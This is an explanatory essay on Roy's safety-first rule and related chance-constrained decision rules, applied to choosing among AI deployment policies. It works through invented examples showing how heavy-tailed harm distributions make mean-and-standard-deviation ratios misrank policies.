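# Choosing AI deployment policies by the probability of exceeding a harm threshold: Roy's safety-first rule, expected value and heavy tails

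## Roy's rule and the choice among deployment policies

Under Roy's safety-first rule, a person choosing among risky options takes the one with the smallest probability of ending below a level that counts as disaster. The British economist Andrew Donald Roy published the rule in 1952 as advice to investors, and most of the later work on it concerns portfolios, pension funds and insurance. A developer about to release an AI system and a regulator deciding whether to allow the release face much the same kind of choice.

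The developer can choose among several deployment policies. It can withhold the model, or offer gated access only to vetted users, such as security firms or research hospitals. It can open a public API (application programming interface), which lets anyone send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's servers, where staff can monitor use and cut it off. Or it can publish open weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy and modify the system, and nobody can recall it. Even a withheld model can do harm if thieves steal the weights, and withholding also forgoes benefits, some of them protective, since a model that finds software flaws can help the people who patch them. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution, which is a range of possible harms and benefits with a probability for each.

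No published study seems to apply Roy's rule by name to the choice among AI deployment policies, so the case for or against it has to draw on separate research in finance, decision theory, loss statistics, model evaluation and regulation. *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025) is perhaps the closest study. It derives a safety-first rule for a government planner and uses evidence from European farm policy.

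### Harm as a probability distribution

The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and otherwise none, has an expected harm of $5 million. Someone who ranks policies by expected value subtracts each policy's expected harm from its expected benefit and chooses the policy with the largest difference. The spread of harm around its average does not affect the ranking.

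Roy's rule uses a harm threshold, written *h*, which is the level of harm that the decision-maker counts as a disaster, such as $1 billion of damage. The exceedance probability is the chance that harm under a given policy exceeds *h*. If 3 out of 1,000 equally likely futures under a policy involve more than $1 billion of damage, its exceedance probability is 0.3 per cent.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If harm is equally likely to be $40 million or $60 million, the mean is $50 million and the standard deviation is $10 million. The normal distribution is the bell-shaped curve that quantities such as adult height tend to follow when many small independent influences add up. Its mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve, including the chance of extreme values. About one draw in 740 is more than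 three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion is more than six above.

Many quantities have heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are far more likely than a normal distribution implies. Personal wealth is an example, since one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town combined. Options open to the same decision-maker can also differ in their tails. Hyung and de Vries (2004) observe in *Portfolio Selection with Heavy Tails* that stock returns typically have fatter tails than bond returns. Similarly, there is no obvious reason why the harms from open weights and gated access should have tails of the same shape.

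In a power law, also known as a fat tail, the probability that harm exceeds *h* falls roughly as *h* to the power of minus α, where α is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Suppose the index is 1.5 and harm has a 1 per cent chance of passing $100 million. The chance of passing $1 billion is then about 32 times smaller, or 0.03 per cent. A normal distribution centred on zero, with the same 1 per cent chance at $100 million, would put the chance of passing $1 billion below one in 10^100. When the index is 2 or lower, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is infinite, and when it is 1 or lower, so is the mean. If the mean is infinite, the average harm per event never settles as the record grows, because every so often one new event outweighs a large part of the record before it.

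### What Roy proposed in 1952

Roy's article, "Safety First and the Holding of Assets", appeared in *Econometrica* in the same year as Harry Markowitz's "Portfolio Selection", which economists usually treat as the start of modern portfolio theory. Markowitz later wrote that Roy could claim an equal share of the credit. Sullivan (2011), in *A.D. Roy*, points to J. R. Hicks as one of those who had come close before them. Hicks suggested in 1935 that an investor might describe the probabilities by a mean and some measure of dispersion, but he did not propose variance or standard deviation as the measure. Roy and Markowitz did, and both worked with a single investment period.

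Their aims differed. Markowitz's investor trades expected return against variance, according to taste. Roy's investor is afraid of ruin, and there is some level of wealth below which things change in kind. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, citing Roy, describes it as the level below which the investor has to change drastically the usual pattern of consumption or operations, as in a bankruptcy. If *R* is the return and *d* the disaster level, Roy's investor picks the portfolio that solves

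$$\min \; P(R < d).$$

Roy also assumed that this investor knows only the mean and standard deviation of each portfolio's return. These do not determine the probability of disaster, so Roy minimised an upper bound on it, which amounts to maximising the ratio of (mean return − *d*) to the standard deviation. If returns are normally distributed, the ratio and the true probability give the same ranking of portfolios from safest to riskiest. When *d* is the riskless interest rate, the ratio is the Sharpe ratio, which fund managers still use to measure performance.

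Roy also required expected final wealth to be at least as high as the disaster level, a condition that modern summaries often leave out. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) points out this condition and finds that, for an investor who trades continuously, dropping it either makes the problem trivial or turns it into one of hitting a target, for which the best strategy is highly leveraged. The ratio gives a simple version of the reason. When the mean is below the floor, the numerator is negative, so a larger standard deviation raises the ratio toward zero and the rule favors gambling.

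### From a floor under returns to a ceiling on harm

Roy wrote about returns, which should not fall too low, whereas harm should not rise too high. To convert one into the other, let harm be *H* = −*R* and the threshold *h* = −*d*. An investor whose floor is a loss of $1 million has *d* = −$1 million and *h* = $1 million, and ending below the floor is the same event as losing more than the threshold:

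$$P(R < d) = P(-H < -h) = P(H > h).$$

Applied to deployment, Roy's rule is to choose the policy with the lowest probability of exceeding the harm threshold. The safety-first ratio becomes the threshold minus mean harm, all divided by the standard deviation of harm, and a higher ratio is supposed to mean a safer policy. With a threshold of $1 billion, mean harm of $100 million and a standard deviation of $300 million, the ratio is 3, which would correspond to the one-in-740 chance above if harm were normally distributed.

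*H* measures harm without subtracting benefits. Roy's investor received the gains and bore the losses, so a single figure for final wealth made sense. But a developer earns the revenue while third parties suffer the damage, and subtracting one from the other would let a large enough commercial success cancel a catastrophe. A drawback of leaving benefits out of *H* is that Roy's rule ignores them. If some policy brings the exceedance probability to zero, a developer who follows the rule must adopt it, however much good the alternatives would do.

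Roy's condition on the mean matters here too. Without it, if a developer is convinced that rivals' models will probably push total harm past the threshold *h* whatever the developer does, the rule can favour the policy with the widest spread of outcomes, even a reckless release, because only a wide spread leaves much chance of staying under *h*.

*Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* applies a version of the rule to farm policy, in which a planner maximises the probability that a recipient's outcome reaches a given level. The planner can find the best overall policy by choosing, for each type of recipient, the treatment with the highest probability of success. A developer who sets the terms of access to an AI system group by group cannot expect the same method to give the lowest probability that total harm crosses a threshold, because that total depends on all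 the groups together. One group of users can cause enough damage to cross the threshold alone, or several groups can each cause a tolerable amount that together exceeds it.

### Telser's and Kataoka's rules

Writers use the name "safety-first" for two further rules, and the three can give different advice. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, kept Roy's disaster level but turned the probability into a constraint. For deployment, with *B* for benefit and *p* for the highest exceedance probability that the decision-maker will accept, the rule is

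$$\max \; E(B - H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(H > h) \le p.$$

This is a chance constraint. Among the policies that pass the test, the chosen one is the one with the highest expected value. Arzac breaks ties in expected value by choosing the policy with the lower probability of ruin.

Long before Roy, the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet held that a person should exclude options that carry an unreasonable risk before comparing the rest by their expectations. This resembles Telser's rule more than Roy's, since Condorcet did not ask for the smallest possible risk. Insurers reasoned similarly. According to *Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, the classical theory amounted to choosing the reinsurance arrangement with the highest expected profit, provided that the company's probability of ruin stayed under a limit. Guldberg, an earlier writer on the subject,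 thought that this limit had to come from outside the theory, as *p* and *h* must in an AI deployment decision.

Shinji Kataoka's rule, from 1963, fixes the probability and lets the level move. Kataoka's investor maximises the return that the portfolio will reach with a given probability, say 99 per cent. In terms of harm, the decision-maker looks for the policy with the lowest level ℓ that harm exceeds with probability no greater than *p*:

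$$\min \; \ell \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(H > \ell) \le p.$$

Banks call ℓ value at risk (VaR), the loss level they expect to exceed only with a stated small probability. If harm is normally distributed, ℓ is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. NYU Stern's *Objective Functions* (2002), a set of lecture slides, uses 1.65 for a *p* of 5 per cent. Neither Roy's rule nor Kataoka's accounts for how far harm exceeds the level in question. Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases, is the usual measure of this.

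An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be. The threshold is $1 billion, and net benefit means benefit minus harm.

| Deployment policy | Expected net benefit ($ million) | Probability that harm exceeds $1 billion | Harm exceeded with 1% probability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | −10 | 0.1% | 400 |
| Gated access | 300 | 0.2% | 250 |
| Public API | 900 | 0.8% | 900 |
| Open weights | 1,200 | 2.0% | 1,600 |

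A developer who maximises expected value publishes the weights. Under Telser's rule with a 1 per cent limit, open weights are ineligible and the public API is the best remaining policy. Kataoka's rule at 1 per cent leads to gated access, and Roy's rule leads to withholding. The choice also depends on the limit. Telser's rule leads to gated access at 0.5 per cent and to withholding at 0.15 per cent, and below 0.1 per cent no policy qualifies. Chance constraints can rule out every option. In Arzac's small two-asset example, no portfolio satisfied a limit below 35 per cent.

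Withholding and gated access swap ranks because their exceedance curves cross. Gated access has the lower 1 per cent level but the higher chance of exceeding $1 billion in harm. If one policy's exceedance probability were lower at some thresholds and no higher at any, that policy would stochastically dominate the other, and choosing between them would not require a value of *h*.

Roy's and Kataoka's rules are more closely related in portfolio theory. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, assume that all portfolios have the same shape of return distribution and differ only in mean and spread. The two rules then give the same portfolio at exactly one value of the probability limit, if the disaster level is below the mean return of the least variable portfolio. If the disaster level is at or above that return, Roy's rule has no finite solution,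 though Kataoka's still has one when the probability limit is strict enough. Roy's rule always has a solution when the choice is among four listed policies. The shared shape is the assumption a developer has least reason to make, because monitoring and the power to shut off access may change the far tail of the harm distribution much more than the middle.

### Two separate questions

A decision-maker who chooses a deployment policy by minimising or capping the probability of exceeding a harm threshold will sometimes give up a great deal of expected value, and needs a reason for doing so. Roy thought the fear of disaster was reason enough, and doubted that a person seeking advice would be grateful to hear "maximise expected utility". *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) is less favourable to this tradition, and notes that its theorists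 assume the priority of survival as a preference. On that reading, anyone who uses the rule still has to argue for the preference and for the particular threshold.

A developer could accept everything Roy said about disaster and still go wrong by using the ratio, computed from a mean and a standard deviation, as a substitute for the probability. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to non-normal returns with a Cornish-Fisher expansion, a formula that corrects the normal approximation for features such as skewness. Such corrections need the relevant averages to be finite. For a power law with a tail index of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite, so the ratio has no useful value, while the probability of exceeding $1 billion is still well defined, though hard to estimate.

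## Derivations: when the ratio matches the probability and when heavy tails break it

With μ for a policy's mean harm and σ for its standard deviation, the safety-first ratio is

$$k = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio *k* is the number of standard deviations between the mean harm and the harm threshold. Roy's argument for maximising *k* gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold, and this bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Getting the probability itself from *k* requires assuming that the harm distributions of all the policies have the same shape.

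### Roy's derivation from Chebyshev's inequality

According to Pav, Roy started from Chebyshev's inequality, which follows from a simpler result. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches *c* times its mean is at most 1/*c*. For example, if the average household in a village owes $1,000, at most one household in ten can owe $10,000 or more.

The squared distance of harm from its mean is never negative, and its own mean is the variance σ². The same fact therefore gives

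$$P(|H-\mu|\ge k\sigma)=P\big((H-\mu)^2\ge k^2\sigma^2\big)\le \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Harm that exceeds *h* lies more than *k* standard deviations above the mean. That event is part of the event in the formula, which also includes harm far below the mean. So when the mean is below the threshold,

$$P(H>h)\le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

With a ratio *k* of 10, the exceedance probability is at most 1 per cent. A higher *k* lowers this upper bound, so Roy advised investors to pick the option with the highest *k*. *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* gives the same account of how Roy reached the criterion.

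Some later writers thought this argument was more general than it is. When Fred Hanssmann proposed the probability of survival as an investment criterion in 1968, *A Comment on "Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion"* replied that Roy had already removed the need to assume normality, because finite means and variances are enough. They are enough to calculate Roy's upper bound on the probability of disaster, but they don't determine the probability itself, which matters to an investor who wants the best chance of survival.

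### The one-sided bound and its worst case

Chebyshev's inequality spends part of its allowance on harm far below the mean, which nobody fears. A one-sided version, usually credited to the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, removes the waste. Add a constant *t* ≥ 0 to the deviation *H* − μ before squaring:

$$P(H-\mu\ge k\sigma)\le\frac{E(H-\mu+t)^2}{(k\sigma+t)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(k\sigma+t)^2}.$$

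The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = σ/*k*, where it equals

$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The gain shrinks as the ratio grows. At *k* = 1 the ceiling drops from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, but at *k* = 10 it drops only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) describes this ceiling as the exact worst case over all distributions with a given mean and variance, so lowering it requires more information. According to *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024), only one distribution attains the ceiling, and it has two possible outcomes. For *k* = 3, harm equals the threshold with probability 10 per cent and is otherwise a third of a standard deviation below the mean.

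Both ceilings fall as *k* rises, so ranking policies by either ceiling gives the same order as ranking them by *k*. A developer who maximises *k* therefore chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case probability of exceeding the threshold, where the worst case is taken over all distributions with that policy's mean and standard deviation. That may be sensible for a developer who knows only those two figures for each policy. But Roy's rule compares the probabilities themselves, and a policy with a lower ceiling can still have a higher probability of exceeding the threshold.

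Chebyshev's bound is often far above the actual probability. In *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, a 1952 handbook from the US National Bureau of Standards, Savage calls it "a very poor estimate" of large deviations from a normal mean. By Savage's tables, someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation needs a ratio of about 31.6 to guarantee an exceedance probability of at most 1 in 1,000. For a normal distribution, a ratio of 3.1 is enough. Savage adds that the probability equals the bound only in exceptional cases, but that the reader might have such a case.

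### Distributions of the same shape

If harm is normally distributed under every policy, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns each distribution into the same standard bell curve. Writing Φ for the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below a given value,

$$P(H>h)=P\!\left(\frac{H-\mu}{\sigma}>k\right)=1-\Phi(k)=\Phi(-k).$$

This falls steadily as *k* rises, so the policy with the highest ratio also has the lowest exceedance probability.

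The ratio can rank policies correctly even when harm is not normally distributed. Suppose harm under every policy equals μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* has one fixed distribution and only μ and σ differ between policies. Statisticians call such a set of distributions a location-scale family. The exceedance probability is then *P*(*Z* > *k*), so the ratio again gives the right ranking. This holds even if *Z* has a heavy tail, provided its variance is finite. With such a tail, however, converting *k* into a probability with the normal formula gives a figure that is far too low.

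In portfolio theory, if the returns on a set of assets are jointly normal, every weighted mix of them is normal too, so the return distributions of all the portfolios an investor can build have the same shape. Deployment policies are not mixtures of a common set of assets, so a developer cannot use this argument to assume that their outcome distributions share a shape.

### Two policies in the wrong order

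Measure harm in units of $100 million and set the threshold at *h* = 10, or $1 billion. Under Policy A, harm follows a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 3. The probability that harm exceeds any level *x* of at least 1 is *x*⁻³. For a tail index α above 2 and a minimum of 1, the mean and variance are

$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha-1)^2(\alpha-2)},$$

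which gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. Under Policy B, harm is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of harm | Pareto, tail index 3 | Normal |
| Mean harm | 1.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Safety-first ratio *k* | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Chebyshev's ceiling | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| One-sided ceiling | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| Probability by the normal formula | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00043 |
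| True exceedance probability | 0.001 | 0.00043 |

Policy A has less than a third of Policy B's expected harm and nearly three times its ratio, so it is better on both expected value and the ratio. But it is more than twice as likely to cause over $1 billion of harm, so Roy's rule, applied to the true probabilities, selects Policy B. Maximising the ratio can therefore lead to a different choice from the rule it is supposed to implement. The example doesn't settle whether the lower chance of disaster is worth so much more expected harm.

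The ratio is misleading because Policy A's standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary outcomes. Harm stays at or below 2 in seven cases out of eight, which keeps the standard deviation small and makes harm above 10 look unlikely. But the Pareto tail falls only as a power of *h*. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 divides Policy A's probability of exceeding it by eight, while Policy B's drops from 0.00043 to less than 10⁻²³.

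The ratio favours Policy A at every threshold, but Policy B is less likely to exceed any threshold above about 9.6, and its advantage grows as the threshold rises. Harm above 10 is also more severe under Policy A, averaging 15 compared with about 10.4 under Policy B.

For Policy A, the normal formula underestimates the probability of exceeding the harm threshold by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Chebyshev's upper bound is ten times the true probability. This is a much better error for a regulator to make, but it still leads to the wrong choice of policy.

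A tighter ceiling does not necessarily help. Savage's handbook includes Gauss's inequality for distributions with a single peak. This inequality lowers the ceiling to about 0.0055 for Policy A and 0.040 for Policy B, so Policy A still appears safer.

### The ceiling as a limit

The bounds work better in a chance constraint. If the ceiling is below the limit *p*, so is the probability. Rearranging the one-sided bound gives the test

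$$k\ge\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}-1}.$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this condition to train AI agents, where "policy" means the agent's way of choosing actions. Any agent that passes the test satisfies the original limit on costs, but the test also rejects some agents that satisfy it. At *p* = 1 per cent, the required ratio is 9.95. Policy A just fails, with a ratio of 9.8 and a true probability of 0.1 per cent. Policy B fails by a wide margin, although its true probability is even lower.

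Operations researchers tried a similar approach much earlier. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* used Chebyshev-type inequalities to look for tolerance levels that depend relatively little on the form of the distribution.

Bank regulation also allows for not knowing the shape of the distribution. Under the Basel rules that Barrieu and Scandolo discuss, a bank's capital charge for market risk depends on its average value at risk multiplied by at least 3. The regulator can raise this factor to 4 if the bank's model performs badly in tests against actual results. Stahl offered a justification for the multiplier in 1997. If a bank assumes a normal distribution with mean zero, the loss it should exceed with probability 1 per cent is 2.33 standard deviations. Under Chebyshev's inequality, that loss could be as high as 10 standard deviations, or 4.3 times as much. At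 5 per cent the factor is 2.7. The multiplier therefore roughly covers the worst distribution with the same variance.

By the same reasoning, rarer events need a much bigger multiplier, about 10 at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and about 210 at 1 in a million. A factor of 3 or 4 would therefore give little protection to a developer who estimates a one-in-a-million loss from a normal curve.

A decision-maker who knows something about the tail can do better. Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, call Chebyshev bounds "quite conservative" and replace the variance with a partial moment, an average that counts only outcomes on the bad side of a reference level. For harm, choose a level *t* below *h* and take the average amount by which harm exceeds *t*, counting zero whenever it does not. Then

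$$P(H>h)\le\frac{E[\max(H-t,0)]}{h-t}.$$

The best choice of *t* gives an upper bound of about 0.0034 for Policy A and 0.0011 for Policy B. Both are within a factor of four of the true values and put the policies in the right order, though bounds could give the wrong order in another case. The bound does respond to the tail, which barely affects Policy A's standard deviation.

The drawback is that someone has to know the partial moment. Atwood and colleagues estimate it from data, using the example of a farm with six possible activities and ten past observations. With a minimum income target of $90,000, limits of 0, 5 and 10 per cent on the probability of failure all produce the same plan, because ten observations are too few to distinguish probabilities below one in ten. An AI developer with a record of ten incidents would have the same problem. Atwood and colleagues also point out that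 a tighter bound leaves less room for error in the model or the sample, so a more conservative bound may be preferable where underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it.

### When the variance is infinite

Lowering the tail index of the Pareto distribution from 3 to 1.5, with the minimum still at 1, gives a mean of 3 and an exceedance probability at *h* = 10 of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3.2 per cent. The variance is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no upper bound below 1 on this probability.

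A spreadsheet will still return a standard deviation for any finite list of past harms, but the figure depends heavily on the length of the list. Since about one harm in *n* exceeds *n*^(2/3), the largest of *n* recorded harms is typically around that size. Its square, divided by *n*, adds roughly *n*^(1/3) to the sample variance. In a record of 100 harms, the largest is around 22 and adds about 4.6, while in a record of a million it is around 10,000 and adds about 100. The sample standard deviation therefore does not converge as the record gets longer, but grows roughly as *n*^(1/6).

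The sample ratio therefore shrinks as the record grows. It is typically about 2 for 100 harms, 0.7 for 10,000 and 0.3 for a million, while the true exceedance probability stays at 3.2 per cent. If a public API had 10,000 recorded harms and open weights had 100, all drawn from this distribution, the ratio would usually make open weights look much safer only because fewer harms were on record.

Chebyshev's inequality applies to the recorded harms because, as Savage remarked, "a sample acts as a population." The share of recorded harms above *h* therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the sample ratio. This bound covers only the harms already recorded and does not limit the next one.

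The partial-moment bound still applies here because it needs only a finite mean. It gives a ceiling of about 16 per cent, which is five times the true probability but still informative. If the mean is also infinite, this bound fails. Extreme value methods can still be used, because they estimate the exceedance probability from the largest observations instead of from the mean and variance.

The variance can be hard to estimate even when it is finite. If the tail index is between 2 and 4, as it is for Policy A, the average fourth power of harm is infinite, so the sample variance converges on the true value slowly and with occasional large jumps.

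### Lognormal harm

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Lognormal quantities tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. For an incident, these factors might include the number of people affected, the loss per person and the duration. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, but its mean, variance and all higher moments (the averages of the quantity's higher powers) are finite. Chebyshev's inequality therefore always applies, and the sample ratio converges as the sample grows.

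If *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of harm, then

$$\mu=e^{m+s^2/2},\qquad \sigma^2=(e^{s^2}-1)\,e^{2m+s^2},\qquad P(H>h)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln h-m}{s}\right).$$

A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as Policy A, and therefore the same ratio of 9.8, exceeds 10 with probability 0.00007. This is one-fourteenth of the Pareto figure and less than Policy B's 0.00043, so choosing by the ratio would have given the right policy if Policy A's harm had been lognormal. The same value of *k* can therefore correspond to a probability of 5 × 10⁻²³ for a normal distribution, 0.00007 for a lognormal, 0.001 for a Pareto and 0.010 in the worst case.

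The ratio can also rank policies wrongly when every policy has lognormal harm, if *s* varies between them. Lognormal distributions with different values of *s* have different shapes, so they do not form a location-scale family. Let Policy C have *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, giving a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Let Policy D be lognormal with Policy B's mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1.5. Policy C has the higher ratio, 3.9 against 3.3, but also the higher exceedance probability, 1.07 per cent against 0.61 per cent.

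Taking logarithms solves this problem. The logarithm of harm is normal here, so the ratio (ln *h* − *m*)/*s* ranks lognormal policies exactly. The ratio is 2.3 for Policy C and 2.5 for Policy D. This method depends on knowing that the tail is lognormal and not a power law, and moderate outcomes may provide little evidence of which it is.

### Pav's correction

Pav's approach to non-normal returns is to go back to the probability that Roy wanted to minimise and express it on the scale of the ratio. For harm, the adjusted ratio is

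$$k^*=-\Phi^{-1}\big(P(H>h)\big),$$

the value of *k* at which a normal distribution would have the same exceedance probability. It equals *k* when harm is normal. For Policy A it is 3.09 and for Policy B 3.33, which is the right order. Of course, anyone who can compute *k*\* this way already knows the probability and has no need of a ratio.

To avoid that circle, Pav approximates *k*\* from moments with the Cornish-Fisher expansion. The first correction uses skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³, which is positive for a distribution with a long upper tail. For harm over a single period, with skewness γ, it amounts to solving

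$$k^*\approx k-\frac{\gamma}{6}\big(k^{*2}-1\big).$$

Positive skewness lowers the score if *k*\* is above 1 and raises it if *k*\* is below 1. Pav points out this reversal because economists often assume that investors always like positively skewed returns. The next term adds excess kurtosis, which is based on fourth powers of the distance from the mean and gives even more weight to extreme outcomes.

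With skewness alone, the correction performs unevenly on lognormal harm:

| Lognormal harm | Skewness | Normal formula | After correction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D (mean 5, s.d. 1.5) | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |
| Same mean and s.d. as Policy A | 1.9 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00001 | 0.00007 |
| Policy C (mean 1.65, s.d. 2.16) | 6.2 | 0.00006 | 0.040 | 0.011 |

It is almost exact for the mildly skewed Policy D. It overstates the probability for Policy C by a factor of nearly four, but it ranks C and D correctly. In the middle row, it removes most of a very large error but still understates the probability by a factor of seven.

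The correction is undefined for Policy A, because a power law has finite skewness only if its tail index is above 3 and finite kurtosis only if it is above 4. Both could be calculated from any sample, but the results would drift upward as the record grew, just as the standard deviation does for an index of 1.5. Using more moments may not help even when all of them are finite. For example, other distributions share every moment of the lognormal, so its moments don't identify it.

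Pav has modest expectations of the method even for ordinary investments. In one example, an asset with a daily ratio of 0.07 and a skewness of −1 has an adjusted ratio of 0.0719 over 60 days and 0.0698 over 252 days. Pav calls trying to maximise the adjusted criterion "largely a quixotic pursuit", because such differences are much smaller than the error in estimating the criterion, and estimating higher moments adds to that error. The disaster level in this example is only about half a standard deviation from the mean over 60 days and 1.1 over 252 days. Thresholds for catastrophic harm would normally be much further out, where the correction is large and the data needed to estimate it are scarce.

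### A better option with a lower ratio

The ratio can fail even without a heavy tail. Pav considers an asset with a mean return of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a ratio of 0.1 when the disaster level is zero. A second asset is identical except that it pays an extra 0.25 with probability 1 in 10,000. It stochastically dominates the first because it is never worse and occasionally much better. Yet Pav calculates its ratio as 0.0995, so an investor who maximises the ratio would reject it. The bonus raises the standard deviation by a larger proportion than the mean, because the standard deviation counts unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones.

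In a deployment decision, the bonus could be a safeguard that works only some of the time. Suppose Policy B gains a shut-off mechanism that works one time in five, independently of everything else, and cuts harm by 2 units ($200 million) when it does. Mean harm falls from 5 to 4.6, and the exceedance probability falls from 0.00043 to 0.00034. But the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so the ratio falls from 3.33 to 3.18. A regulator who graded developers by this ratio would penalise them for installing the mechanism.

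An exact value of *k*\* cannot make this mistake, since a dominant policy has an exceedance probability at least as low at every threshold.

### Many small harms and shared causes

The best defence of the normal formula is the central limit theorem, by which the standardised sum of many independent quantities with the same finite-variance distribution approaches a normal distribution. Pav applies the theorem to long-term investors. Their log return over several years is the sum of many daily log returns, so it should be roughly normal even if the daily log returns are not.

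The equivalent for an AI system would be many small, unrelated mistakes. Suppose a public API has a million users, and each suffers an average of $100 of harm a year, with a standard deviation of $1,000. If the harms are independent, total harm has a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of only $1 million, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of users. Savage lists an inequality, due to Sergei Bernstein, for independent quantities that cannot differ from their means by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is $100,000 per user, the probability that the total exceeds its mean by $10 million is below about 10⁻¹⁶. Chebyshev's upper bound for the same event is 1 per cent. For harms of this kind, a total above $1 billion is practically impossible, and treating the total as normally distributed doesn't change that conclusion.

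Each harm must also be small compared with the threshold. The sum of 100 independent harms that each follow Policy A's Pareto distribution has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.7. If the sum were normally distributed, it would exceed its mean by ten standard deviations with probability below 10⁻²³. But a single harm of about 88 would take the sum that far if the others were at their average, and the chance that at least one of the 100 is that large is about 1 in 7,000. The central limit theorem therefore gives no useful guidance this far into the tail, even though the harms are independent and have finite variance.

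Independence is the condition that an AI deployment is most likely to break. Every user of an API may depend on the same model weights, so a faulty update reaches all of them at once, and a trick that defeats the safeguards for one attacker can work for thousands. Savage's notes on Chebyshev's inequality for sums state that averaging uncorrelated quantities tightens the bound in proportion to their number, but that there is hardly any gain if the covariances are about as large as the variances. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the harms of each pair of the million users raises the standard deviation of the total from $1 million to about $100 million, which lowers the ratio at a threshold of $1 billion from 900 to 9.

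Correlation also changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose the million users' harms are independent in normal times, but with probability 1 in 1,000 a flaw in the model affects everyone and adds $2 billion. Total harm is either close to $100 million or close to $2.1 billion. Its mean is $102 million, its standard deviation is about $63 million and its ratio is 14. The normal formula puts the chance of exceeding $1 billion below 10⁻⁴⁵, but the actual chance is 1 in 1,000. Adding another million users would not lower that chance, since the flaw would affect them too.

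This distribution is close to the two-outcome case in which the one-sided bound is exact. If the flaw brought the total to $1.01 billion instead of $2.1 billion, the ceiling would be 0.00102, almost the same as the true probability of 0.001. One common point of failure thus produces roughly the exceptional case in Savage's warning, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is then little more than the probability of that failure.

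## Arguments from rational choice: a probability limit against expected value

Even a developer who knew each policy's exact probability of exceeding the harm threshold would need a reason to choose by that probability. Economists usually judge such rules against expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Maximising expected value is the special case in which utility is benefit minus harm in dollars.

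### Roy's rule as expected utility

Roy's rule is another special case. Give every outcome with harm at or below the threshold a utility of 1, and every outcome above it a utility of 0. Expected utility is then

$$E[u(H)]=1\cdot P(H\le h)+0\cdot P(H>h)=1-P(H>h),$$

so the policy with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest exceedance probability. Levy and Sarnat (1972), in *Safety First*, accordingly chose the subtitle "An Expected Utility Principle".

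Someone who follows Roy's rule therefore averages over probabilities just as someone who maximises expected value does, but values the outcomes differently. Under the step utility, harm of $999 million is no worse than no harm, and harm of $1 trillion is no worse than harm of $1.001 billion. Under expected value, each extra dollar of harm counts the same, however large the total. Many reasonable valuations lie between these two.

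Other rules based on probabilities are less coherent. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, examines the rule of choosing whichever of two options is more likely to leave you better off. The rule favours a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $100 over not betting. It favours not betting over the mirror image, a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 49 per cent chance of winning $100. Yet if the two bets are independent, the mirror image gives the better result 74 per cent of the time, so the rule favours it over the first bet and the preferences run in a circle. Roy's rule can't produce circular preferences, because it compares every policy with the same threshold and so gives each a single score.

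### Why a fixed limit breaks the axioms

Telser's rule, which maximises expected value subject to a fixed limit on the exceedance probability, does not correspond to any utility function. Arzac credits this observation to the economist Karl Borch. Under a fixed limit, no gain in expected value can make up for even a small increase in probability above the limit. Arzac points out that this contradicts two axioms of utility theory, continuity and independence.

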